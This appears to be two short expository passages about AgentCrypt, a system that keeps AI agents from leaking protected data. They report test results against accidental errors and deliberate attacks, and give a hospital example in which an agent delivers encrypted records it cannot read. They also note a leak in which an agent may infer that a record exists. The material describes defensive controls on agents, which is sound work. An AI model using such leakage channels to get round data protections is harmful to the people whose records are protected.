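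AgentCrypt was tested on 914 scenarios, including accidental errors and deliberate attacks. The agents gave the right result in about 84% of them, and unauthorized people could not read protected data in any of them. In 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, the agents never completed the task correctly, but the data stayed protected. The guarantee requires the data's owner to label every sensitive item in advance. If a label is missing, the system stops instead of releasing the item.

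The hospital could make its engine one of the approved tools, so that every statistic would include noise. A noisy count is useless for the ward with only four patients on a drug, but an agent could deliver the encrypted records to the patients' doctor without being able to read them. The agent might still notice whether a record exists, so it shouldn't also write queries for the engine.
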